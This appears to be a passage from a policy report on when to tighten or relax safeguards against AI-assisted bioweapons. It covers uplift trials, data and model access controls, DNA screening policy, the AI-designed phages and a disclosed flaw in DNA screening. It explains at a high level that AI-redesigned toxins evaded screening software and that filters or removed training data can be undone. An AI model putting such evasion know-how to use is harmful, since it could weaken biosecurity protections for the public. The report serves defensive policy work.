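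Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. When 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 kept them the same. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

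Opinions also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as growing consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have changed their answers only to match the others. A panel should therefore keep the first round of answers.

The "what if" questions were probably the most useful part of the exercise. If a future trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group did, the respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. The respondents thus recorded in advance how much such a result should worry them. A panel could do the same before every trial, which would make it harder for members to explain away a result they dislike.

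### Do the tests overstate the danger?

Peppin and colleagues argue that information is only an early step towards an attack, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and the intention to use them. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials. They concluded in 2024 that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for future studies to examine the whole chain of steps. Several of them worked for AI developers, which have an interest in lighter rules, but others came from universities and a research institute, and their affiliations don't affect whether the argument is sound.

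Some experts still hold a similar view of chatbots. The Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy called their net effect on present risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting in September 2026. He thought models built specifically for biology could change this.

On the other side, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that laboratory inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience make their view worth hearing, although the virologists in the forecasting survey also had plenty of experience and greatly overestimated what beginners could do.

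Another objection is that most of the reassuring studies used models that few people would choose today. RAND and OpenAI ran their studies before AI models outscored experts on biology tests, and the models in the 2025 laboratory trial are now more than a year old. The finding that GPT-4 gave no significant uplift was fair, but it is nearly useless for judging a model released this autumn.

Critics of the tests are right that a high score doesn't establish a high chance of an attack, and the people who worry about null results are right that the low completion rate in 2025 may not hold now. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about why the beginners failed. If hands-on skill was the main barrier, repeating the trial with 2026 models should produce similar results, but if bad advice was the main barrier, the AI group should do much better. The forecasters leaned towards hands-on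 skill, with a median prediction of 7 percent success for a 2026 repeat and 11 percent for one in 2030.

Neither answer would be much evidence about trained attackers. The METR post calls for starting work now on studies of expert teams, because they will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at something new is difficult to define, and the research itself could be dangerous. A panel that waits for clear evidence about beginners might find that a more capable group has already benefited.

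### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Many reassessments will end without a clear answer, so the panel needs a third possible finding, "unresolved", besides "threshold met" and "threshold not met". It should also decide in advance what happens after that finding. Otherwise the current rules will stay in place by default whenever the evidence is poor.

As with a missed deadline, a chatbot on its developer's servers can usually stay in use while a better test is run, but a release of open weights should wait. The METR post accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk for such a chatbot if misuse is unlikely and the developer has stronger safeguards ready.

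The panel then has to ask whether more evidence could change its advice. If every plausible result of a new trial would lead to the same safeguard, it should recommend the safeguard now and save the cost of the trial. If the result could change the decision, the trial is probably a bargain. In the forecasting survey, a finding of fivefold uplift raised the estimated chance of a major outbreak by 0.4 percentage points. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the increase would add $4 billion to the expected loss in one year, about 2,000 times the price of the 2025 trial. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the trial would still be worth paying for if it had even a modest chance of leading to a better decision.

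A panel can also keep asking for more research and never decide. When it calls a question "unresolved", it should name the missing evidence, the organisation that will get it, and a date no more than about six months away. If the next round is unclear too, the panel should vote based on how much harm each possible mistake would do, and publish its probability estimate with the vote. A member who sees a 5 percent chance of serious uplift and one who sees a 20 percent chance may well support the same safeguard without first settling their disagreement.

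## Tightening and relaxing safeguards

After a reassessment, the panel must recommend which safeguard to change and by how much. The four main safeguards it can adjust are controls on data, controls on who may use a model, protections inside the model, and screening of DNA orders. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | What it costs research | How quickly it can change | Can anyone undo it? |
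|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access tiers | Database owners and funders, or a national board if Congress creates one | Applications, waiting and secure computing | Weeks for one dataset, a year or more for a general rule | A restriction, yes. Publication, no |
| Managed access to a model | The developer | Identity checks, delays and some wrongly refused applicants | Days | Yes, while the weights stay private |
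| Safeguards built into a model | The developer | Refused questions and weaker results on some useful tasks | Days for a filter, months for retraining | A filter, yes. Replacing data left out of training means more training |
| Synthesis screening | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | Higher costs, delayed orders and paperwork | Weeks or months for software, about a year for a national rule | Yes, but a supplier can't recall DNA it has shipped |

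The last column matters most. A developer can tighten a chatbot's filter and loosen it days later. Opening a dataset is just as easy, but nobody can close it again. The panel should therefore want much better evidence before it opens data or weights than before it loosens a filter.

### Controls on data

For each of the Biosecurity Data Levels, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest roughly these controls:

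- **BDL-0:** no restrictions, with optional monitoring.
- **BDL-1:** managed access. The provider logs who takes what, limits bulk downloads and looks for unusual behaviour.
- **BDL-2:** users also prove their identity and log in with a hardware key. Hidden watermarks help to trace a leak.
- **BDL-3:** somebody approves each use, and the work takes place in a trusted research environment.
- **BDL-4:** the provider screens people before they can apply, and adds measures such as facial recognition.

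A trusted research environment is a secure computer system that holds the data. Researchers send their code to it and get back only results that have been checked. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are still unproven for large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or a deal with a big cloud company. They would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because someone with the weights would have much of what the model had learned, even without the data itself.

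Several of the proposed tools are not ready. Watermarks are hard to preserve when people edit a sequence. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour would raise false alarms because nobody yet has a good record of normal behaviour to compare against. It may be impossible to hide data from a system's own administrators while scientists work on it. A panel could order logs, identity checks and download limits fairly soon, but the controls for the top two levels still need a lot of research.

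These controls would cover only new data, so they could not make public data private again. The panel should relax them one level at a time, much as the recombinant DNA committee did with its containment levels. First, more people could use the data inside the secure system. Then approved users could take copies, and finally the owner would publish it.

### Controls on models

When a model runs on its developer's servers, managed access is the easiest safeguard to adjust. For example, Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic keeps protein design and some other research biology abilities out of general access in its most capable model. If a reassessment went well, Anthropic could open those abilities to more people in stages. Meanwhile, the restriction mostly burdens people who struggle to prove who they are or why they need the model, such as students and scientists at very small companies.

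Protections inside a model include refusal training and filters that check questions and answers. A developer can also leave dangerous data out of training. The National Academies warn that this may make the model worse at useful work such as vaccine design, and the developer can't reverse it by changing a setting. If the panel expects to relax a restriction within a year or two, it should usually recommend a filter.

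That advice changes if the developer plans to publish the weights, since users can then remove a filter. Leaving data out of training, the hardest safeguard to relax, gives more lasting protection in that case, though further training can restore some of the missing ability.

### The DNA screening policy of November 2026

Nucleic acid screening takes place when a design on a computer is about to become a physical molecule. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps.

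In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department web page, records that President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework a year later. The replacement was 15 months late.

Meanwhile, the old framework was due to tighten on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. Setting a date in advance can start a change on time, but suppliers also need guidance to comply with it.

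On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the new policy works:

1. NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests the screening systems.
2. Suppliers put orders above a short minimum length through a screening system that NIST has verified. They also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
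3. Anyone with federal life-science funding buys synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
4. New benchtop machines refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.
5. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution.

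Outside testing is an improvement because the old framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. But the policy doesn't cover private laboratories that take no federal money. It also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require it.

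**The burden on research** is probably modest per order, though it adds up. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally makes a supplier turn away revenue. Competitors that skip screening may win those sales. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT also expects a huge amount of extra work for universities' biosafety officers.

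Against these costs, *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for each £1 spent. Two of its three authors work for an advocacy group that wants mandatory screening. Any such ratio also depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The estimate is a reason to think screening is worth having, but a panel shouldn't use it to decide how strict screening should be.

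Suppliers' support for regulation deserves some caution too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the policy's risks. Gammack may well be right about the danger, but a company that already screens would also gain if its competitors had to pay for screening.

Screening software can change faster than the rules. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that when researchers found a flaw in screening software, its makers shipped fixes before the study came out in October 2025. The new policy takes 340 days to phase in and reaches full force in October 2027. NIST's work also depends on funding. Stanford biologist Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and that the money is uncertain.

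The policy would be easy to undo, perhaps too easy, because a later administration can revise it without Congress, as the current administration did with the 2024 framework. The government must review the policy at least every four years, which is slow because the field's software needs fixing between reviews. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier and requires the Commerce Department to review the rules every two years.

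Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted in 王's account, objects that the policy does not apply outside the United States. Hopkins had argued earlier in the year that American rules may spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That could work for large suppliers but would have little effect on a supplier that sells only in its own country.

### Why open weights can't be tightened later

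If a reassessment finds that a chatbot is too risky, the developer can change the service that everyone uses. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, because each copy runs on somebody else's computer and keeps working even if the developer objects, stops updating it or shuts down.

Late tightening would also hinder legitimate research a good deal and prevent very little harm. A university would delete its copy or apply for permission to keep it, but somebody planning an attack would do neither.

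The panel could still tighten other safeguards, for instance by asking suppliers to watch for the kinds of designs the model produces, or by restricting new data that would make the model more dangerous if people trained it further. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling such data well would reduce concern about releasing models openly and might spare developers some complicated safeguards. If they are right, restricting a few datasets could leave many models unrestricted, though it wouldn't help with dangerous data that are already public.

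The panel can't reverse the release of a model's weights, so it is better to test the model first. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for six months while outsiders test it, and publish the weights if they find nothing alarming. Scientists who have to run models on their own computers, perhaps because they work with confidential patient data, would have to wait those six months, though the panel could shorten the delay. The trial also wouldn't prove the model safe, since a better AI agent might later make it more useful to an attacker.

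### The case against over-restriction

The mpox researchers' wait of several weeks for AlphaFold 3 shows how a sensible precaution can delay legitimate researchers. In early 2020, according to the National Academies, scientists published the structure of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein six weeks after its genetic sequence became available. A tool such as AlphaFold could now predict the structure of a similar protein in hours, but a vaccine team that has to wait several weeks for access loses most of the time the tool would have saved.

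The main problem was that the safeguard was based on the sequence, with little regard for who was asking. Vaccine designers have to work with proteins from dangerous viruses, so a filter for those proteins alone will mostly catch people like them. Jason McLellan, who told the committee about the delay, had helped discover the changes that stabilise the spike protein in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. A less well-known laboratory might have waited longer. Approving vaccine groups in advance would have prevented most of the delay without opening the service to everybody.

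This is only one case, and it became known because a scientist described it to a committee. Without figures on how many people each safeguard turns away, nobody can say whether such delays are rare. The panel should require whoever runs a restriction to publish the number of applications, the typical and longest waits, and the number of mistaken refusals.

EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, doubts that academic groups could afford to manage access to their models. Publishing a model's weights costs almost nothing, but managing access requires computers that are always running and staff who can check applicants, often for years after the grant that paid for the model has ended. A group that can't pay might abandon a useful tool, or rush to publish it before a rule requiring managed access takes effect.

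Public money could solve much of this. A shared platform like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for sensitive data could also host academic models. The panel should make managed access compulsory only once the platform is open, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. That would delay some protection, but the rule wouldn't protect much anyway if the people it applies to couldn't afford to follow it.

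### RAND's strategy and the outbreak exemption

RAND takes a more protective view, though not an extreme one. Steph Guerra led its August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that no single failure defeats them all. As Axios describes them, the report's nine measures manage access to information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying.

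Guerra told Axios that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She is most concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, because drug companies already keep much of their material private. She wants large new collections of biological data to help cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Axios notes the drawback that the same tools and data are behind some of today's most exciting medical advances.

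When an attacker has to get past several safeguards, a panel can remove one that burdens researchers too much and keep nearly all the protection by strengthening another. Suppose that data controls, managed access, built-in protections and DNA screening each independently stop 70 percent of attempts (the figures here are invented). Then 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent of attempts, get past all four. If the panel removes one of the first three, 2.7 percent succeed. If it also improves DNA screening to stop 90 percent, the figure falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.9 percent.

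Real layers are less independent than those in the example, and an attacker doesn't always have to pass all of them. Releasing a model's weights openly removes two layers at once, managed access and built-in protections. In the example, the two remaining layers would let 9 percent of attempts through. So the argument for layers is also a reason to be especially careful with open weights.

RAND also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail. Better vaccines and hospitals also help against natural outbreaks, and they don't restrict scientists' use of data. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, and regards DNA screening as only one measure among many. A panel that repeatedly has to choose between security and research should consider preparedness first.

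Data restrictions are hardest to justify during an outbreak, when scientists most need the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that policymakers lift them for any pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". This is right in principle, since the pathogen is already spreading and a faster vaccine could save many lives, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant.

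A national health agency should be able to start the exemption before the World Health Organization declares an international emergency, perhaps when the agency first asks for a vaccine. The WHO declared an emergency for mpox on 14 August 2024, about three months after AlphaFold 3 came out. If the vaccine team applied during those three months, an exemption tied to the declaration would not have helped it.

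The exemption is also hard to reverse, because data that scientists publish during the outbreak will stay public after it ends. That is acceptable for ordinary sequences of the spreading virus, which laboratories around the world will be collecting anyway, but more worrying for experiments on how the virus could become worse. The panel could let every qualified vaccine group use the data from those experiments within a day or two, inside a secure system, and decide separately whether to publish them. This would be slower than complete openness, and a group without a good internet connection or an established reputation could still lose out.

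### Rules that make relaxation happen

A restriction tends to stay in place after the reason for it has gone. The people it protects rarely notice it, the researchers it burdens may have moved to other work, and an official who lifts it will take the blame if something goes wrong. A general promise to review the restriction won't change this, so the panel needs rules that force it to decide whether to keep the restriction.

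**An expiry date** on a restriction requires the panel to vote to keep it, rather than wait for someone to complain. This date should be separate from the trigger condition's expiry date. The panel also needs a rule for missed votes. A restriction on a hosted model could drop by one level after 30 days' public notice, because the developer can restore it later. A restriction on unpublished data or weights should stay in force, but the panel's chair should have to explain the delay publicly every month until the vote.

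Expiry dates can become a formality if members renew every restriction without reassessing it. The panel could require a new assessment for each renewal, or an outside review after at most, say, three renewals. Both measures take staff time, so the panel should have few restrictions to renew.

**A burden of proof that shifts with time** could keep precautionary restrictions from lasting indefinitely. Such a restriction starts because nobody can rule out a danger, and it may never end if researchers have to rule the danger out completely. For the first year or so, the rules could require developers to show that a restriction is unnecessary. After that, the panel would have to show why it is still needed.

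The shift makes sense only if somebody has been looking for the danger. Suppose the panel starts with a 10 percent belief that a model is dangerous, and each year a new study would reveal the danger half the time if it existed. Assume too that the studies are independent and never raise false alarms. After one clean study, the probability is:

P(dangerous, given a clean study) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053

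It falls to about 2.7 percent after two clean studies and 1.4 percent after three. Without any studies, it stays at 10 percent however many years pass. The panel should therefore shift the burden after a set number of good studies, with a deadline for completing them. Otherwise an agency could keep a restriction forever by never funding the research, or a developer could escape one by refusing to cooperate and waiting. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the burden should not shift.

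**Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing** stop a safeguard from flipping back and forth. A home thermostat, for example, may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that it doesn't switch every few seconds around 19.

Test results vary by chance. For example, a panel might test 100 new beginners every six months on a harmless laboratory task that 15 percent of beginners can complete with a chatbot's help. If the panel tightens the chatbot's safeguards whenever 15 or more succeed and relaxes them whenever fewer do, the safeguards will change after about half of the tests, even though the chatbot has not. If it instead tightens them at 20 or more and relaxes them at 10 or fewer, each test has only about a 10 percent chance of changing them.

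The drawback is that a chatbot's restrictions then depend on its past results as well as its current ones. If 15 beginners succeed with each of two identical chatbots, the one already under restriction stays restricted, while the one that has never reached 20 stays unrestricted. Competitors of the unrestricted chatbot will call that unfair, with some reason. The panel can reduce the problem by running a larger trial when a result falls between the two thresholds, or by using several small steps instead of one large restriction.

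### Banks and the buffer that regulators can release

Banking supervisors have tried something similar on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and regulators let them use it when the financial system is under stress.

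The starting point is the credit gap. It measures how far a country's ratio of private debt to national income has risen above its long-run trend, in percentage points. The guideline asks for no buffer when the gap is 2 points or less, and a buffer of 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when it is 10 points or more. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

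A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A one-point change in the gap moves the buffer by only about 0.3 percentage points, so the rule needs no separate thresholds to prevent large swings.

Regulators don't have to follow the formula. By late 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had raised the buffer to 1 percent, although British credit was well below its long-run trend and the formula gave a buffer of zero. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit the economy, the committee cut the buffer to zero with immediate effect so that banks could keep lending, an option it would not have had if it had followed the formula.

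Rebuilding the buffer took much longer. The committee said in March 2020 that it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year. The buffer returned to 1 percent in December 2022 and reached 2 percent in July 2023. Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut can take effect at once.

A panel on biological AI could copy the published guideline, the freedom to depart from it, and the duty to explain, but it shouldn't copy the timing. Banks need time to raise capital, and the buffer has to be released quickly to help in a crisis. An AI developer about to publish a dangerous model can't be given a year's notice of a restriction. Relaxing safeguards quickly makes sense during an outbreak, but usually not for an irreversible decision.

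The buffer also rests on much better data. Regulators see credit figures every quarter, banks report their losses, and market prices change daily. The Basel Committee could compare its thresholds of 2 and 10 points with many past banking crises. There is no comparable history of AI-assisted biological attacks, so a formula for biological AI would look more scientific than it was.

### How the clozapine programme ended

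Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. It causes a severe loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, in roughly 1 patient in 100, and a few of those patients die. When the drug reached the US market around 1990, patients needed regular blood tests to keep getting it. By the 2010s, a formal restricted-distribution programme required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and patients to enrol.

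The programme protected patients but also kept some of them from a drug they needed, because doctors avoided the paperwork and a missing blood result could interrupt treatment. In November 2021, after a troubled change to the programme's systems, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped enforcing some requirements. Three years later, the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safe use. The FDA told doctors and pharmacies in February 2025 that it no longer expected them to take part, and formally ended the programme that June.

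The FDA kept the warning on the drug's label and still recommends the blood tests, but the results no longer have to be reported before a pharmacy dispenses the drug. A panel could do the same with an AI model. It could stop requiring users to be approved but keep logs and a way to report misuse.

This looks like the process a panel would want. A restriction had visible drawbacks, independent experts reviewed it in public, and the regulator acted within months of their vote. But the restriction wasn't lifted until about 35 years after the first blood-test rules, even though doctors had an enormous amount of evidence. A new patient has weekly tests for six months and then a test every two weeks for the next six, or about 39 in the first year, so a thousand new patients would produce about 39,000 results. Good data weren't enough to get the restriction removed, and an expiry date might have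 prompted a review years earlier.

With clozapine, a doctor could also stop the drug if a patient's blood count fell, and the harm didn't spread to anybody else. If ending the programme turned out to be a mistake, the FDA could bring it back. But an epidemic caused with the help of a published biological model would spread, and restoring safeguards wouldn't recall the model.

Attacks are too rare to give the panel frequent data, but it can measure how well the safeguards work. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goal that by 2030 more than 80 percent of DNA suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A panel could make such results a condition for relaxing a restriction on a model, if the model's main danger lies in designs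 that people would have to order as DNA.

They also want buying DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, but they give no number for that target. They could easily set one, such as a maximum wait for a legitimate order. A panel could measure waiting times and count wrongly refused users every month, whereas a good laboratory trial of uplift might come twice a year. Most of the panel's new figures would therefore be about the burden of its restrictions. Members would have to remember that they hear less about the danger partly because it is harder to measure.

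## Two research results of 2025 tested against the if-then rule

Within seven months of the National Academies' report of March 2025, one research team had reported making working viruses designed with AI, and another had announced that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software DNA suppliers use to check orders. No standing panel existed to deal with either result. Applying such a panel's cycle to both suggests where it would have helped and where it would have got in the way.

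### Sixteen working viruses

The National Academies committee had said that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. It also said that if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself, someone should assess the risk of weapons development.

According to Nature, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, posted a paper on 17 September 2025 that came close to describing one. They had used Evo, a family of genome language models, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Evo models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper on 6 August 2026.

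The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The team made and tested 285 of the most promising. Sixteen of them, or 5.6 percent, produced working viruses, and some multiplied faster than the natural phage used as the template. The aim was medical. Bacteria can become resistant to a single phage, but in the laboratory a mixture of the new phages overcame *E. coli* resistant to the original.

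Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) describes several precautions the team took. The model was not trained on viruses that infect people. The team chose a well-studied phage that is harmless to people and grew it only in harmless laboratory bacteria. The 16 new phages infected two related strains of *E. coli* but none of the six other strains the team tested. The experiments took place in dedicated safety cabinets, and the equipment never left the containment area.

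These precautions made the experiment itself very safe, but we can infer less from them about what other people could do with the model. The Arc Institute's claim that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences" because of the missing training data is too strong. Other scientists have already restored some of Evo 2's ability with such viruses by training it further. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University made the same objection in a *Science* commentary quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They called the safeguard commendable but said it could be partly circumvented, and that nobody yet knows how easily or how completely.

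### Was the condition met?

The phages are viruses, and they copy themselves. The committee did not limit its condition to viruses that infect people, so it doesn't matter that these are harmless. The remaining question is whether the result meets the "novel" and "predictably" parts of the condition.

The new genomes differed from their nearest natural relatives by 67 to 392 mutations. The most unusual was 93 percent identical to a known phage, which would make it a new species under some definitions. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told The New York Times that the viruses were not radically new, because they rely on the same underlying biology as natural ones. Chan and colleagues likewise report that Evo 2's working phages stay within a narrow evolutionary range, but that this doesn't remove the safety concern. The committee set no minimum difference, so a virus that nobody has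 found in nature counts as novel.

"Predictably" is harder. About 17 of every 18 designs failed, so nobody could predict that a given design would work. But a team doesn't need every design to work. If each had an independent 5.6 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 52 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁵² ≈ 0.95

The result was predictable by that standard, because a competent team could plan a project around it. The calculation applies only to phages of this kind, and only when the people working with them know them very well. Scientists would have to repeat the work with other groups of viruses to learn whether the success rate holds.

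It is also unclear how much of the success was due to the AI. Half of the working phages had picked up mutations, according to Simon Jackson of Waikato University in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, so natural evolution helped to finish some of the designs. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, praised the laboratory work but complained that the paper lacked explicit baselines for judging the model. If simpler ways of varying a natural phage worked nearly as often, much less of the success would be due to the model. A panel would want that comparison before drawing any conclusions about uplift.

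The condition, as worded, was narrowly met. A stricter reader could insist on a higher success rate or a less familiar virus, and the committee's text does not rule out that reading. But meeting the condition only leads to an assessment, which takes a few months of expert work, so a generous reading makes sense. A stricter reading would make sense if the consequence were a ban.

The committee set no expiry date for its finding that no tool could design a virus from scratch, so readers could easily take it as current after the phages made it debatable. In February 2026, *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a University of Virginia blog post summarising the report, repeated in the present tense that no available tool could design a working new virus. The post doesn't mention the phages, which by then had been public for almost five months.

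The committee's two conditions about data would have given no warning, because they concern data on virulence and on how diseases spread, whereas Evo learned from DNA sequences, many of them public for years. Bloomfield and colleagues cite King's paper as an example of work based only on sequences that might force them to revise their data levels.

### Reactions to the phages

Few experts disputed the science. They disagreed about how worried to be.

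Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than with ordinary chatbots, because someone has to test the designs one by one in a laboratory and few work. Kerstin Göpfrich of Heidelberg University told Nature that the possibility of misuse is a problem throughout biology, not just with AI. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

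Hie also defended the decision to let anyone download Evo 2. In Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026), he argues that natural pathogens are the greater risk because they are easier to get and produce, and that developers can build safety checks into an AI model but not into evolution. He is probably right that natural pathogens are the greater risk today. But people who download an open model can alter their copy and remove its checks, and a panel would also have to consider how the risk is changing.

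The biologist Víctor de Lorenzo was more worried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, he writes that the same approach could in principle produce viruses that attack useful bacteria, and that extending it to viruses of more complex organisms would bring graver dangers as well as medical opportunities. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Doni Bloomfield said he would not extend the approach that far without safeguards. Allison Berke of RAND said in the same article that nobody knows whether the first signs of viral design mean the full ability is six months, a year or longer away.

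Other critics were more concerned about governance than about the phages. Hanke praised the team's precautions in *The New York Times* but said that such scientists "don't get any guidance from anywhere". Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio said much the same to *Scientific American*. Bloomfield, Berke, Hanke and Webster all helped write the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, so their agreement counts for less than four independent opinions. Their complaint is easy to check, however. Juli Peretó, a biochemist in Valencia who did not help write the proposal, also noted that the team's precautions went beyond what the law required.

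### Did anyone run the assessment?

It is unclear whether an official body assessed the phage result. The committee had asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to run the if-then strategy, but the institute received a new name and new instructions three months before the paper appeared. *Scientific American* and *The New York Times* mention no official assessment in their reports on the paper. The Department of Defense could have made one in secret, but a secret assessment would not have helped the scientists who were asking for guidance.

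The U.S. Government policy on dangerous research, issued 10 months after the phage paper first appeared, would not have required one either. It covers purely computational design only if a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. (The policy uses this phrase for countries, institutions and people, though *The New York Times* took it to mean a dangerous virus such as smallpox.) The laboratory half of the project would also normally fall outside the policy, which covers only work that could seriously harm society, and that is sensible for a harmless phage. The policy promises an interagency group to monitor advances in AI and biology, but does not require the group to assess what a particular experiment implies about the next virus.

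A panel could have answered that question fairly quickly. Under the 90-day deadline suggested earlier for a usable condition, it would have published a finding by 16 December 2025, almost eight months before *Science* published the paper. A reasonable finding might have been:

- **Capability:** demonstrated for small, well-studied phages, in expert hands. Not demonstrated for any virus that infects people.
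- **Weapons risk:** little immediate change. The work required skill, a suitable laboratory and hundreds of tests, and a virus that copies itself in bacteria may have none of the other properties that make a pathogen dangerous.
- **Advice:** no restriction on phage research. Test, under secure conditions, how much ability further training restores, and find out whether the success rate holds for other harmless phages.
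- **Next condition:** start a new reassessment before any team tries to extend the method to viruses that infect animals or plants.

The last item would probably have been the most useful. The committee's condition covered every virus from a harmless phage to a human pathogen, so once the phages had met it, no later warning point remained. The panel could also have asked the project's funders, which included the National Science Foundation, to make grants conditional on teams telling the panel before they moved to a riskier kind of virus.

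The panel could not have done much about Evo 2 itself, because anyone could already download it. At best, the finding would have helped the developers of the next model decide what to test before releasing it.

### The flaw in DNA screening

The other case began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety among protein scientists. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer, then asked DNA suppliers whether their software would catch the results. The software missed most of them because it relied heavily on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and a redesigned protein could look different but perhaps still work as a toxin.

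The response took two years:

1. **October 2023: private warning.** The researchers went directly to the leaders of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) puts the number of companies at four. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, Greg McKelvey, advised Horvitz not to distribute the paper. The team also contacted the suppliers' trade consortium and federal biosecurity experts, AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports.
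2. **Late 2023 to about autumn 2024: repair.** Suppliers, software makers and researchers worked on the problem in confidence for 10 months. Microsoft's team kept producing new test cases while the software makers improved their products.
3. **December 2024: first publication.** The team released a preprint on the process, results and recommendations, which Microsoft lists among the project's papers.
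4. **2 October 2025: journal publication.** *Science* published the study, with the sensitive data and software under controlled access.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* calls this a two-year confidential project. But the preprint came out after about 14 months, so presumably only the details stayed confidential for the full two years.

The response followed the practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public after a repair. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, one of the software makers, helped work out whom the team could tell. They decided to tell people who already had the tools and expertise to reproduce the experiment within hours, since keeping it secret from them would gain little, and to let everyone else wait. This is a good rule for small technical groups, but it doesn't help decide whether to tell a minister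 or a panel member, who may need to know about a problem without being able to reproduce it.

### How well the repair worked

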